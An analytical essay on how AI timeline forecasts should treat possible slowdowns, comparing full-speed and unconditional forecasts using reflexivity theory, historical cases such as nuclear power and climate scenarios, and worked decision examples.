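A forecast that assumes full speed is useful even to someone who is sure that governments will agree on a pause, because a country that secretly breaks the agreement will go as fast as it can. In Gan's main example, a rival begins six months behind the paused leader. It would need 12 months at full speed to catch up, partly because it could no longer learn from the leader's new discoveries. The rival's computing power grows during the pause, so after two years it would need only 5.7 months. A shorter catch-up time gives the leader less time to respond, so deterring cheating takes more monitoring. In the example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, which happens about 19 months into the pause.

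Halving the cost of monitoring would make the agreement workable for almost 32 months, short of the five-year pause Plan A calls for. Doubling the cost would make the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan's figures for how much each country values cooperation are assumptions, so these results don't prove that Plan A would fail, but they do show what its supporters would have to improve.

### What would have happened anyway

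One objection to the baseline argument is that AI might not develop at full speed even without the law. Suppose Congress is considering a bill that would certainly delay a milestone past 2028. At full speed, the milestone would have a 55% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. The chance that AI companies will delay it past 2028 on their own is 40%, and the chance that the bill passes is 50%. For simplicity, the last two chances don't depend on each other or on how hard the engineering is.

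| Baseline | Chance of arrival by the end of 2028 | Apparent effect of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 55% | 55 points |
| No bill, but companies may slow down | 0.55 × 0.6 = 33% | 33 points |
| Unconditional | 0.33 × 0.5 = 16.5% | 16.5 points |

The bill's real effect is 33 points. A full-speed baseline overstates this effect by including delays that the companies would have caused anyway. Using the unconditional baseline halves the apparent effect, because that baseline already includes a 50% chance that the bill passes.

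The objection is correct, but the analyst can only get the 33% by starting with the 55% and then adjusting for what the companies might do. A full-speed forecast is the right starting point for measuring a policy's effect, but not always the right baseline. It is the right baseline when the question is what all slowdowns together would achieve, or when no other slowdown is likely.

Budget forecasters have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress, publishes a baseline that assumes current laws will generally stay the same. The CBO presents it as a benchmark for measuring proposed laws, not as a prediction of what Congress will do. If a tax cut is due to expire in two years, the baseline includes the extra revenue after that date, so a bill to extend the tax cut shows up as a cost.

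Critics complain that such a baseline misleads people when the law is almost certain to change. For example, George W. Bush's tax cuts were due to expire at the end of 2010, but Congress extended them for two years and then made most of them permanent. For more than a decade, Congress also kept overriding a formula that would have cut Medicare's payments to doctors, before repealing it in 2015. Anyone who treated the baseline as a prediction would have expected more tax revenue and lower Medicare spending than was likely. The CBO responded by publishing alternative projections that assumed Congress would keep acting as it usually had.

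Readers can misread a full-speed forecast in the same way, and the error can be larger. The CBO includes a tax increase in its next baseline once Congress passes it, but a full-speed forecast leaves out even enacted laws that slow AI, so each new restriction moves it further from the likely date. The CBO's method is closer to a forecast based on commercial incentives under current law. AI forecasters could sensibly follow the example of the CBO's alternative projections and publish a second date that includes the slowdowns they expect.

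### Forecasts that change what they predict

The third argument is about reflexivity, the effect of a published forecast on the event it forecasts. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that comes true because people act on it. If depositors wrongly believe their bank is about to fail, they all withdraw their money and the bank fails. A forecast can also prevent the event it predicts. If a radio station predicts a traffic jam on the main road, drivers may take other routes and leave the main road clear.

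Applied to AI, the argument goes as follows:

1. An alarming forecast makes a slowdown more likely.
2. The slowdown then makes the forecast wrong.
3. So nobody can publish a correct unconditional forecast.
4. A full-speed forecast avoids the problem, because it makes no claim about whether a slowdown will happen.

The first premise is plausible. Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project says Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. But forecasts can also speed up a technology. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law, which began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. Chip companies then used it to plan their research, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because everyone knew that a company that didn't keep up with the predicted pace would fall behind its competitors.

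A forecast that powerful AI will arrive early could attract investors in the same way. This weakens the fourth step. A full-speed forecast assumes no slowdowns, but it doesn't exclude the extra investment it might attract, so reflexivity can affect both conditional and unconditional forecasts.

The third step has a long history. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing one can make it false, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. Two papers challenged this view in 1954 by proving that a public forecast can still be correct after everyone has reacted to it. Herbert Simon's paper dealt with polls that influence elections, and Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* dealt with price forecasts that influence markets.

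For a probability, a simple graph shows the idea behind the proof. It plots the published probability along the bottom and the true probability that results from publishing it up the side. The forecast is correct wherever the two are equal, which is on the diagonal line from 0% to 100%. The true probability can't be below 0% or above 100%, so the curve is on or above the diagonal when the forecaster publishes 0% and on or below it when she publishes 100%. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, at what mathematicians call a fixed point.

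Suppose the full-speed chance that a milestone arrives by the end of 2028 is 55%. A slowdown would prevent this, and the probability of a slowdown is 0.8 times whatever figure the forecaster publishes. If she publishes P, the true chance is

0.55 × (1 − 0.8P).

| Published chance | Chance of a slowdown | True chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 44% | 31% |
| 31% | 25% | 41% |
| 41% | 33% | 37% |
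| 38% | 30% | 38% |

If she publishes 55% as an unconditional forecast, it will be 24 points too high. If she corrects it to 31%, people worry less, a slowdown becomes less likely, and 31% is too low. The only unconditional forecast that stays correct after people react to it is about 38%, found by setting the true chance equal to the published forecast P, which gives P = 0.55 / 1.44. As a full-speed forecast, 55% is still correct however people react.

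### When no single figure works

The proof requires the reaction to be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. Suppose instead that governments will certainly stop AI if the published figure is 40% or more, and will do nothing if it is lower. The true chance is then 0% after any forecast of 40% or more and 55% after any lower forecast, so no forecast can be correct.

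This is less of a problem if the forecaster doesn't know exactly where the threshold is. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 30% and 50%. If she publishes 37%, there is about a one-in-three chance that her forecast has crossed the threshold. The chance of arrival is then about 0.55 × ⅔, or 37%, so her forecast is again correct by her own estimate. Real governments would also react to many things besides a published forecast, which makes a sharp threshold unlikely.

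The forecaster also has to know how people will react, which is the harder requirement. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster needs to know every equation describing the market, including how far suppliers will believe her. A correct forecast could therefore exist even if no one were able to find it.

Palacio-Vera's own model is more encouraging for self-defeating forecasts. In it, some people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy. If there are enough of them, and people learn from their mistakes, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people trust her. A government that restrains AI because it expects companies to race ahead behaves a little like those drivers.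 The forecaster's credibility matters much more when everyone copies everyone else, as depositors do in a bank run. Companies that speed up because they expect their rivals to do the same are more like those depositors.

Copying can also make more than one forecast correct. Suppose the true chance is 30%, but rises to 60% if the published forecast is above 50%, because investors then pay for a huge extra effort. A published forecast of either 30% or 60% would be correct, so the forecaster's choice between them would help determine the outcome.

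Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo proves a more optimistic result. A forecaster who can choose partly at random can always find forecasts that are accurate on average, even if people's reactions jump suddenly. In the example with a threshold at 40%, she could publish 39% on 72 occasions out of 100 and 41% on the other 28. The milestone would arrive in 55% of the first group and none of the second, so its overall frequency and her average forecast would both be about 40%.

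This method helps little with AI timelines, because the forecaster needs many similar cases to learn how people react, and there will be only one first arrival of AC. Perdomo also warns that forecasts can pass every such test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. In the example, the forecaster's predictions barely differ between the cases where the milestone has a 55% chance and those where it has none.

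Even a forecaster who knows the correct figure may have a reason to publish another, as *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* discusses. Suppose her penalty is the square of the difference between her forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the milestone arrives by the end of 2028 and 0 if it doesn't. An honest forecast normally gives the lowest expected penalty, but in the earlier example she does best by publishing 41%, when the true chance is 37%. The higher figure makes a slowdown slightly more likely, so the outcome is easier to predict, and that outweighs the loss of accuracy. The gain is tiny here, but a forecaster who wanted a slowdown would have a stronger reason to exaggerate.

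### How much reflexivity matters

The example assumed a very strong reaction to one forecast. Most slowdowns probably have other causes, such as the security failures that led OpenAI to pause. Suppose the chance of a slowdown is 30% plus 0.1 times the figure the forecaster publishes. If she forgets about her own influence, she will publish 0.55 × 0.7, or 38.5%. The true chance will then be 36.4%, so her forecast will be about two points too high.

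She doesn't need to know exactly how strong the reaction will be either. In the original example, the slowdown probability was 0.8 times the published figure, and the correct forecast was 38%. With a multiplier of 0.5, the correct forecast would be 43%, and with a multiplier of 1, it would be 35%. Her uncertainty about how people will react changes the forecast by only a few points, which is less than the disagreement about the technology among forecasters at the AI Futures Project. So it's still possible to get an unconditional forecast right, although reflexivity makes it harder.

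## Arguments for forecasting the actual date

An unconditional forecast is harder to make than a full-speed one, so it needs a good reason. The simplest is that AI development may not proceed at full speed. Another is that people who repeat a full-speed forecast often leave out its condition. Some critics also object that a date for the fastest possible development makes the speed look like a fact of nature, when companies and governments are choosing it. Climate scientists have argued about similar questions since 2001, and both sides of the AI debate can learn from what happened to the climate scenarios.

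### Technologies that people slowed down

Someone who asks when AI will reach a milestone usually wants to know about the world she is going to live in. The case for answering that question directly has four steps:

1. A forecast should describe the future that people will probably get.
2. People have often slowed or abandoned valuable technologies that were technically feasible.
3. AI is similar enough that somebody may well slow it too.
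4. So a full-speed date may describe a future that never happens.

There is plenty of evidence that people slow technologies down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists technologies that she thinks have slowed drastically because of worries about safety or ethics. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Almost no countries pursue human cloning, although no explicit agreement stops them and cloning might make them more competitive.

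Some technologies advance slowly even when nobody objects to them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but according to Grace nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. About 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses at the time. A forecast of penicillin "as fast as is technically feasible" would have been years too early, even though nobody deliberately slowed the work.

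Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has looked for technologies that somebody had a large incentive to pursue but didn't. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated, including geoengineering, and eleven more that it considers plausible. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a series of case studies by the group, estimates that spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. No large country does it, because nobody has shown that the risks are small. Most climate scientists oppose the research that could show this, and environmental groups have campaigned against particular experiments.

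Another case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, but nobody ran one until several vaccines already had approval.

### Nuclear power in numbers

The third case is nuclear power in the United States. *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, by Gielecki and Hewlett, reports the Atomic Energy Commission's official 1972 forecast of the country's nuclear capacity in 2000. The table compares this forecast with the commission's count of reactors in March 1974 and with the actual capacity in 2000, taken from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. A large reactor produces about one gigawatt.

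| | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Forecast for 2000, made in 1972 | 825–1,500 |
| Operating in March 1974 | 26 |
| Under construction in March 1974 | 52 |
| On order in March 1974 | 119 |
| Actual capacity in 2000 | 98 |

The country ended up with less than an eighth of the lowest forecast. Even if utilities had finished every reactor they had ordered by March 1974, they would have reached less than a quarter of that forecast.

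Regulation was one cause. In its case study of nuclear power, AI Impacts reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s, and cost 9 times as much. The regulator kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. AI Impacts isn't sure whether opponents of nuclear power wanted this result or whether the regulator had no incentive to get plants built.

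But utilities had other reasons to stop building. By the end of September 1974 they had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled 9, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, as inflation made it hard to raise money and expected demand for electricity shrank. The Wilson Quarterly counted 40 cancelled orders in the four years before the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities completed none of the reactors they ordered after 1973.

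If the Atomic Energy Commission had added "assuming no new regulation" to its forecast, the forecast would probably still have been much too high, because weak demand and expensive loans would have stopped many of the plants anyway. A full-speed forecast for AI has the same weakness if the forecaster considers only laws and pauses. Even if she assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", she still has to allow for investors running out of money.

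### What the history implies for AI

These cases are weaker evidence about AI milestones than they first appear. The nuclear forecast was about how many reactors the country would build, while forecasts of the Automated Coder (AC), the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) are about when a capability will first exist. America's first full-scale nuclear power plant reached full power in 1957, so the later slowdown did not delay it.

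A slowdown in one country may not delay a worldwide milestone. While the United States was cancelling reactors, France was building them, and it now gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. If the milestone had been "some country gets most of its electricity from nuclear power", American regulation would not have delayed it. Gene editing is similar. Grace notes that somebody in China edited the genes of human babies and went to prison for it. The norm against this has held almost everywhere, but a forecaster predicting the first gene-edited baby needed to know only when one person would break it.

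Limits on use can still slow the development of a technology. AI Impacts argues that the nuclear industry had fewer chances to learn how to build reactors cheaply and safely because it built fewer of them. It is much less sure that this applies to AI, because a company might be able to develop dangerous systems without deploying them widely.

AI Impacts was looking for examples of restraint, so its list can't show how common restraint is. Estimating how often people slow valuable technologies would also require counting the ones that nobody slowed, such as the mobile phone.

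The main reply to the argument is that AI offers stronger incentives because companies can capture more of its value. Large benefits alone would not be enough to show this, since AI Impacts values its three cases at hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everyone a little, so no company can charge for much of it, but an AI company can sell its product directly. AI Impacts expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and says its biggest reason to doubt its own cases is uncertainty about who would have profited. A reader commenting on *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds that a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, which makes it harder to win politicians' support for regulation.

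Governments also have military reasons to keep going. A country that slows down may fear that a rival won't, and it may not be able to tell whether the rival has. AI Impacts gives the Soviet Union's biological weapons research as the best example of a government secretly doing something most people considered unethical.

Stronger incentives make a slowdown less likely, but companies with some of the strongest commercial reasons to go fast have still supported one. When Amodei called for a voluntary slowdown in 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. The companies' support may not mean much, since they give up little by endorsing a slowdown that depends on everyone else joining in. Still, a forecaster who wants the actual date can't treat the chance of a slowdown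 as negligible.

History is less help with timing. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. That was quick and decisive by political standards, but a similar delay between an AI accident and a shutdown would be too long to stop a SAR due in 2027.

### How the condition gets lost

The argument from careless reading is about communication, and it would apply even if a slowdown were unlikely:

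1. Most people learn of a forecast from a headline, a quotation or somebody's summary.
2. These often omit the condition.
3. A full-speed date without its condition looks exactly like an unconditional one.
4. So many people will think the forecaster has predicted the actual date.

The AI Futures Project's November 2026 update is a good test because the group had decided only three months earlier to be clear about its condition. Lifland and colleagues left the condition out of the title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In the text they assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but they put the forecast in bold and the condition in ordinary type, inside parentheses. The preview text they supplied for social media contains only the title and a sentence about the urgency of the topic, so someone scrolling past the link would have no reason to suspect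 that the forecast had a condition.

The title is also more confident than the post, which says only that SAR will "likely" arrive that year.

Kokotajlo's remark about 2027 in Mother Jones also lacks the condition, but an ellipsis comes right after the prediction, so he may have stated the condition in the words the magazine cut. The rest of the article doesn't mention the condition, though it does warn readers that most people in AI safety expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

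Bloggers treated the condition differently. The Random Archivist wrote in the opening summary of *2027* that "several leading forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027", without mentioning slowdowns. Naam wrote in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the group's recent updates project a singularity "fairly soon". Mowshowitz was more careful. He warned that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than just a possibility, and he mentioned that a slowdown would change the dates.

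The omission made little difference to Naam's argument. He thinks the forecasts are wrong because AI does much worse on real work inside OpenAI and Google than on benchmarks, and that objection applies with or without a slowdown. The omission matters more to a reader who wants to know what will happen next year, because even a modest chance of a slowdown could change the forecast for 2027 from likely to unlikely.

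These examples show that the condition can disappear within days, and that the forecasters were the first to drop it. They don't show how often this happens, because four articles are not a representative sample. Nor do they show that anyone was misled, which would require asking readers whether they thought the date allowed for a slowdown. Many people who read about a researcher's fear of AI in 2027 may assume he is describing what happens if nobody stops it.

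One can also reply that unconditional forecasts fare badly in the press too. *AI 2027* (2025) became famous for its year, and in November 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to it "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been only the year they thought most likely. The same month, Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* treated a later date from Kokotajlo as the failure of the forecast. According to Marcus, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry about having been "sold a bill of goods".

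In that case, people overlooked the probability distribution rather than the slowdown condition. Marcus then made the opposite mistake by declaring that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term. A median around 2030 leaves a substantial chance that AGI arrives before that term ends in January 2029.

So forecasters can't prevent misreadings just by switching to unconditional dates. A reader who hears only the median will be too sure of it in either case, but if the forecast assumes full speed, she will also mistake it for a forecast of the actual date. Forecasters who prefer full-speed forecasts can reduce this second problem by putting the condition where people will quote it. Lifland and Jurkovic did this in April 2025, when they listed all their assumptions directly under the title. In November the group could have done it by ending its title with "Unless We Slow Down".

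### When speed looks like a fact of nature

An astronomer can say when the next eclipse will happen, and nobody can do anything about it. "When AI will arrive if development goes as fast as is technically feasible" can sound like the same kind of statement. According to this objection:

1. The speed of AI development depends on decisions about money, chips and laws.
2. A full-speed date draws attention to the engineering and away from those decisions.
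3. People who think a technology is inevitable won't try to slow it, and may race to build it first.
4. So publishing full-speed dates makes full speed more likely.

Grace describes the attitude behind this worry, writing that many people see technology as an inevitable path, so that trying to slow any part of it would be "both futile and extreme". She thinks that people make real choices about technology and that economic forces are weaker than most people assume. She also suspects that people are biased toward extremes, so that once they conclude nobody can stall AI forever, they treat the possible delay as zero. A forecaster who considers only full speed and a permanent ban would make this mistake by overlooking a delay of two or three years.

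In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) more broadly accuses AI companies and their investors of "deep hype", or promising to transform civilization at some vague future date, which nobody can check now. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that these promises attract money, make one future look unavoidable and help to justify acceleration. Marcus applies a similar criticism to forecasters, calling work like *AI 2027* "practically marketing materials" for companies that want investors to believe AGI is imminent.

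Neither shows that forecasts have this effect. Belsunces Gonçalves's paper is theoretical and draws on public statements, but it doesn't measure whether they change support for regulation. A forecast that SAR will probably arrive next year is also much easier to check than a vague promise, at least if nobody slows development. And alarming dates can encourage restraint, as Lifland and colleagues hoped theirs would.

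The best reply is that naming the condition shows readers that there is a choice. "SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody slows AI down" reminds them that somebody could slow it down. Mowshowitz also pointed out the choice in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. After describing how little time might remain, he added, "We could stop the labs. The labs could choose to stop." Even *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which development slows down and one in which the race continues.

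An unconditional forecast can hide the role of human choices more thoroughly than a conditional one. Suppose a forecaster's median is 2031 because she thinks there is a 40% chance that governments will intervene. She has averaged over their decision as she would any other uncertain event, so someone who sees only "2031" can't tell that the date depends on what governments do.

This reply works only if people see the condition and understand it. "If nobody deliberately slows it down" is a better phrase than "as fast as is technically feasible", which suggests that engineering alone sets the pace. Giving two dates would show the choice even more clearly, for example 2028 without an international agreement and 2035 with one. The objection is a good reason to word full-speed forecasts carefully and publish them with alternatives, but it doesn't favor a single unconditional date.

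### Climate scenarios without probabilities

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, published 40 scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions. The scenarios differed in population, economic growth and technology, but none included new policies to limit climate change, so they resembled AI forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown. The IPCC refused to say which scenarios were more likely. In 2001 it used them to project that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8 °C between 1990 and 2100.

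Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *What is "dangerous" climate change?* (2001) that policymakers need to know whether warming near the top of that range is likely or only barely possible. He argued that if the experts wouldn't give probabilities, people who knew less would make up their own.

Suppose a city needs a new sea wall only if warming exceeds 4 °C, and its engineer has three scenarios, with warming of 2, 3 and 5 °C, but no probabilities. She may treat the scenarios as equally likely and plan for a one-in-three chance of needing the wall. If the people who wrote the scenarios privately think the hottest one has a 5% chance, her estimate of the risk is almost seven times theirs.

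Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, refused Schneider's request in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that researchers in the natural sciences can base probabilities on repeated measurements, but that society has only one future, which depends on what people choose to do. Probabilities for emission scenarios would therefore be expert opinion disguised as science, and could lead people to ignore the uncertainty. They preferred to study the whole range of possible outcomes.

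The same year, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper gave probabilities without predicting policy. In *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming* (2001), they estimated a 90% chance of warming between 1.7 and 4.9 °C by 2100 if governments did nothing to limit climate change. To do so, they had to treat the scenarios as equally likely, the kind of judgment that Grübler and Nakicenovic distrusted. But their result was a conditional forecast with probabilities, like the AI Futures Project's.

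Schneider's warning about improvised probabilities proved right. Around 2011, climate researchers adopted four new emission pathways. The highest, RCP8.5, was the only one without climate policy, and many scientists, journalists and officials came to call it "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized this in *Emissions – the "business as usual" story is misleading* (2020). RCP8.5 required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, which they considered increasingly implausible. It produced nearly 5 °C of warming, while they expected about 3 °C under the policies of the time. They asked researchers to say how likely their scenarios were, and warned that exaggerating the danger could make people give up on reducing emissions.

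Christopher Schwalm and colleagues disagreed that RCP8.5 had become useless. In *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020), they pointed out that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of the pathway. But a scenario that matches the first fifteen years can still be a poor guide to the next eighty.

The climate dispute supports Schneider on one important point. If AI forecasters publish a full-speed date without saying how likely full speed is, readers will guess, and many will assume it is certain. Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection also applies to AI, because a slowdown depends on a few decisions that will be made only once. Forecasters therefore have good reason to give the chance of a slowdown as a rough range, separate from the technical forecast.

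### Where the comparison with climate fails

The 2000 scenarios gave no probabilities for anything, including population growth and technology. AI forecasters already give probabilities for the technology, and a full-speed forecast leaves out only the chance of a slowdown. Much of Schneider's complaint therefore doesn't apply to AI forecasters.

RCP8.5 was also near the top of the range even among scenarios without climate policy, while a full-speed median is by definition in the middle of the forecaster's range. The comparison is therefore no reason to dismiss her median as a worst case. The date by which she sees only a 10% chance of arrival would be a closer equivalent to RCP8.5.

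The reasons for misreading them differ too. RCP8.5 looked less plausible by 2020 partly because wind and solar power had become cheap and coal use had stopped growing quickly. The pathway could go wrong without a law against coal. The equivalent error in an AI forecast would be about the technology and the market, and a forecaster has to avoid it even when she assumes that nobody will deliberately slow development.

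Finally, emissions come from billions of vehicles, furnaces and power stations that people replace over decades, so climate policy usually changes them gradually. Researchers usually have years to revise a climate scenario after governments change course. But a few companies control the most advanced AI, and OpenAI has shown that one of them can stop training its best models almost immediately. An AI forecaster who expects a milestone next year may therefore have to change her date by years after a single announcement.

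## Which forecast helps which decision

If an announcement moved a forecast by years, a team that has to finish its safeguards before a dangerous AI exists would keep roughly the same deadline, while a charity choosing between a quick project and a slow one might switch. The AI Futures Project called full-speed forecasts "more informative" without saying for whom, and whether that is true depends on what "informative" means.

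### Three meanings of "informative"

1. Narrower. The likely dates lie closer together.
2. Useful for a decision. Someone who sees the forecast can choose better than she could without it.
3. Revealing about disagreement. Forecasters who compare their answers find out what divides them.

Full-speed forecasts are usually narrower than forecasts that allow for slowdowns. In the invented distribution from earlier, the 80% interval is about six years long at full speed and more than ten when the forecast allows for slowdowns.

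A forecaster can make any forecast narrower by adding conditions. In the extreme case, "If the Automated Coder arrives in 2028, it will arrive in 2028" has no uncertainty, but it gives no information about when the Automated Coder will arrive. A narrower forecast is more useful only if its condition is likely to hold, or if the reader wants to know what would happen if it did.

### A funder with two projects

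A funder can fund one of two projects. The fast project is worth 10 if the milestone arrives by the end of 2028 and nothing otherwise. The slow project is worth 8 if the milestone arrives later and nothing if it arrives by then. In the invented distribution, the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 is 55% at full speed and 33% once the forecaster allows for slowdowns.

| Forecast the funder uses | Fast project | Slow project |
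|---|---|---|
| Full speed, 55% | 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 | 0.45 × 8 = 3.6 |
| Unconditional, 33% | 0.33 × 10 = 3.3 | 0.67 × 8 = 5.4 |

The results of her projects depend on what actually happens, including any slowdowns, so she should use the 33% forecast and fund the slow project. If she relies on the narrower forecast instead, she will choose the fast project and expect 5.5 from it, but on average she will get 3.3, about 2 less than from the slow project.

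She can avoid this mistake with only a rough forecast of politics. The two projects are equally good when 10p = 8(1 − p), which makes p about 44%. If p is 55% at full speed, the fast project is better only if the chance of a slowdown is below about 19%. An estimate that this chance is somewhere between 30% and 60% is therefore enough for her to choose the other project.

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a person can expect to do by learning it before choosing. Without more information, the funder picks the slow project and expects 5.36. If she could first find out whether there will be a slowdown, she would pick the slow project if one is coming and be sure of 8, and otherwise pick the fast project and expect 5.5. With a 40% chance of a slowdown, she can expect 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 5.5 = 6.5 before finding out.

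| What she learns before choosing | Expected result | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.36 | none |
| Whether there will be a slowdown | 6.50 | 1.14 |
| Whether the milestone would arrive by the end of 2028 at full speed | 6.90 | 1.54 |
| Both | 8.66 | 3.30 |

With these numbers, learning about the technology is worth more to her than learning about the politics, which is a point in favor of the AI Futures Project's choice. But learning both is worth more than the sum of their separate values, because good news about engineering progress helps her much less if a slowdown may still offset that progress.

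### A government that can impose a slowdown

The funder cannot control whether a slowdown happens. But a government deciding whether to impose one needs a forecast for each option, because a single unconditional forecast cannot show how much the slowdown would change the timeline.

A forecaster might publish an unconditional 33% chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2028 and think the government is 50% likely to act. At least two very different beliefs would give that 33%.

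| What the forecaster believes | Chance if the government does nothing | Chance if it imposes a slowdown | Unconditional chance | Effect of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The slowdown would work | 60% | 6% | 33% | 54 points |
| Foreign rivals would carry on regardless | 36% | 30% | 33% | 6 points |

If the government thinks each point is worth $1 billion and the slowdown would cost $20 billion, it should act in the first case and not in the second.

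A government considering a policy needs to estimate AI timelines with and without it. A full-speed forecast roughly gives the timeline without the policy, though companies might slow down on their own. Estimating the timeline with the policy requires a model of its effects, like the AI Futures Project's simulations of limits on computing power.

Both numbers have to be estimated by supposing that the government acts or doesn't, because estimates based on learning that it acted can be badly misleading. The earlier example had 50 fast and 50 slow worlds, with slowdowns in 60% of the fast ones and 10% of the slow ones. This time, a slowdown only lowers the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 from 90% to 60% in a fast world and from 20% to 10% in a slow one.

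| | Slowdown | No slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival in the worlds where this happens | 53% | 42% |
| Chance of arrival if somebody brought this about in all 100 worlds | 35% | 55% |

This slowdown lowers the chance of arrival by 20 points, but an official who read only the first row would conclude that slowdowns speed AI up. This is because governments mostly act in scenarios where AI is already advancing quickly.

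### A student, a safety team and an investor

A student first has to work out which milestone matters to her. If she wants to be an accountant, she should care about when firms will adopt AI. If she wants to help make AI safe before some milestone, she should care about when that milestone will arrive and whether she can finish training in time to help.

Suppose a student is choosing in January 2027 between a one-year course and a five-year doctorate. The doctorate would make her three times as useful as the course would, but neither has any value if the milestone arrives before she finishes. On the invented distribution, the full-speed forecast gives her a 70% chance of finishing the course in time and a 16% chance of finishing the doctorate in time, so the course has the higher expected value, 0.70 to 0.48. The unconditional forecast, which allows for slowdowns, raises those chances to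 82% and 32%, so the doctorate has the higher expected value, 0.96 to 0.82. Possible slowdowns matter more to her the longer her training takes.

A safety team has the opposite problem, because being late costs it far more than being early. If each month late costs L and each month early costs E, the team should set its deadline at the date t where

P(T ≤ t) = E / (E + L).

If finishing late is nine times as bad as finishing early, the best date to finish by is the one with a 10% chance of arrival by then. In the invented distribution, this date is the end of April 2027 at full speed and in July 2027 with slowdowns. A team that uses the full-speed date will therefore finish less than three months earlier than it had to, and it doesn't need to predict what Congress will do.

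Sarma and colleagues reach a similar view in their RAND report. They advise that safety and security measures assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability is much worse than starting an evaluation program too soon. They also give reasons not to overdo it. Money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones, and premature regulation can favor big companies that can afford to comply.

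The investor's needs are the hardest to meet, because her return depends on the reason for a delay as well as its length. Suppose $100 invested in data centers becomes $160 if the milestone arrives by the end of 2028. If the engineering proves too hard, it becomes $80. If a slowdown delays the milestone past that date, customers stay away and it becomes $40.

| What the investor takes into account | Expected value of $100 |
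|---|---|
| Full-speed forecast only | $124 |
| Unconditional date, but not the reason for any delay | $106 |
| Unconditional date and the reason for any delay | $98 |

Even a good unconditional forecast of the arrival date would lead her to expect a small profit from an investment that should lose money on average. She needs to know how much of the 67% chance of late arrival comes from slowdowns.

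### Planning for a wide range of dates

None of these readers should pick one year and plan for it. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also bad if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback.

An organization with enough money can prepare for several dates at once. If the funder could divide her budget, and quadrupling a project's money only doubled what it achieved, she would do best to support both projects. This would reduce the harm from a wrong forecast, but the best split would still depend on which forecast she used. The fast project should get 70% of the money if the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 is 55%, but only 27% if the chance is 33%.

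A late date also changes which projects are worth doing. The later the milestone arrives, the less the world will resemble today's, with different governments and perhaps different leading companies. A project that depends on one minister's support is therefore useful mainly if the milestone arrives early, while training researchers or founding an institution is more useful if it arrives late, because both take years to produce results.

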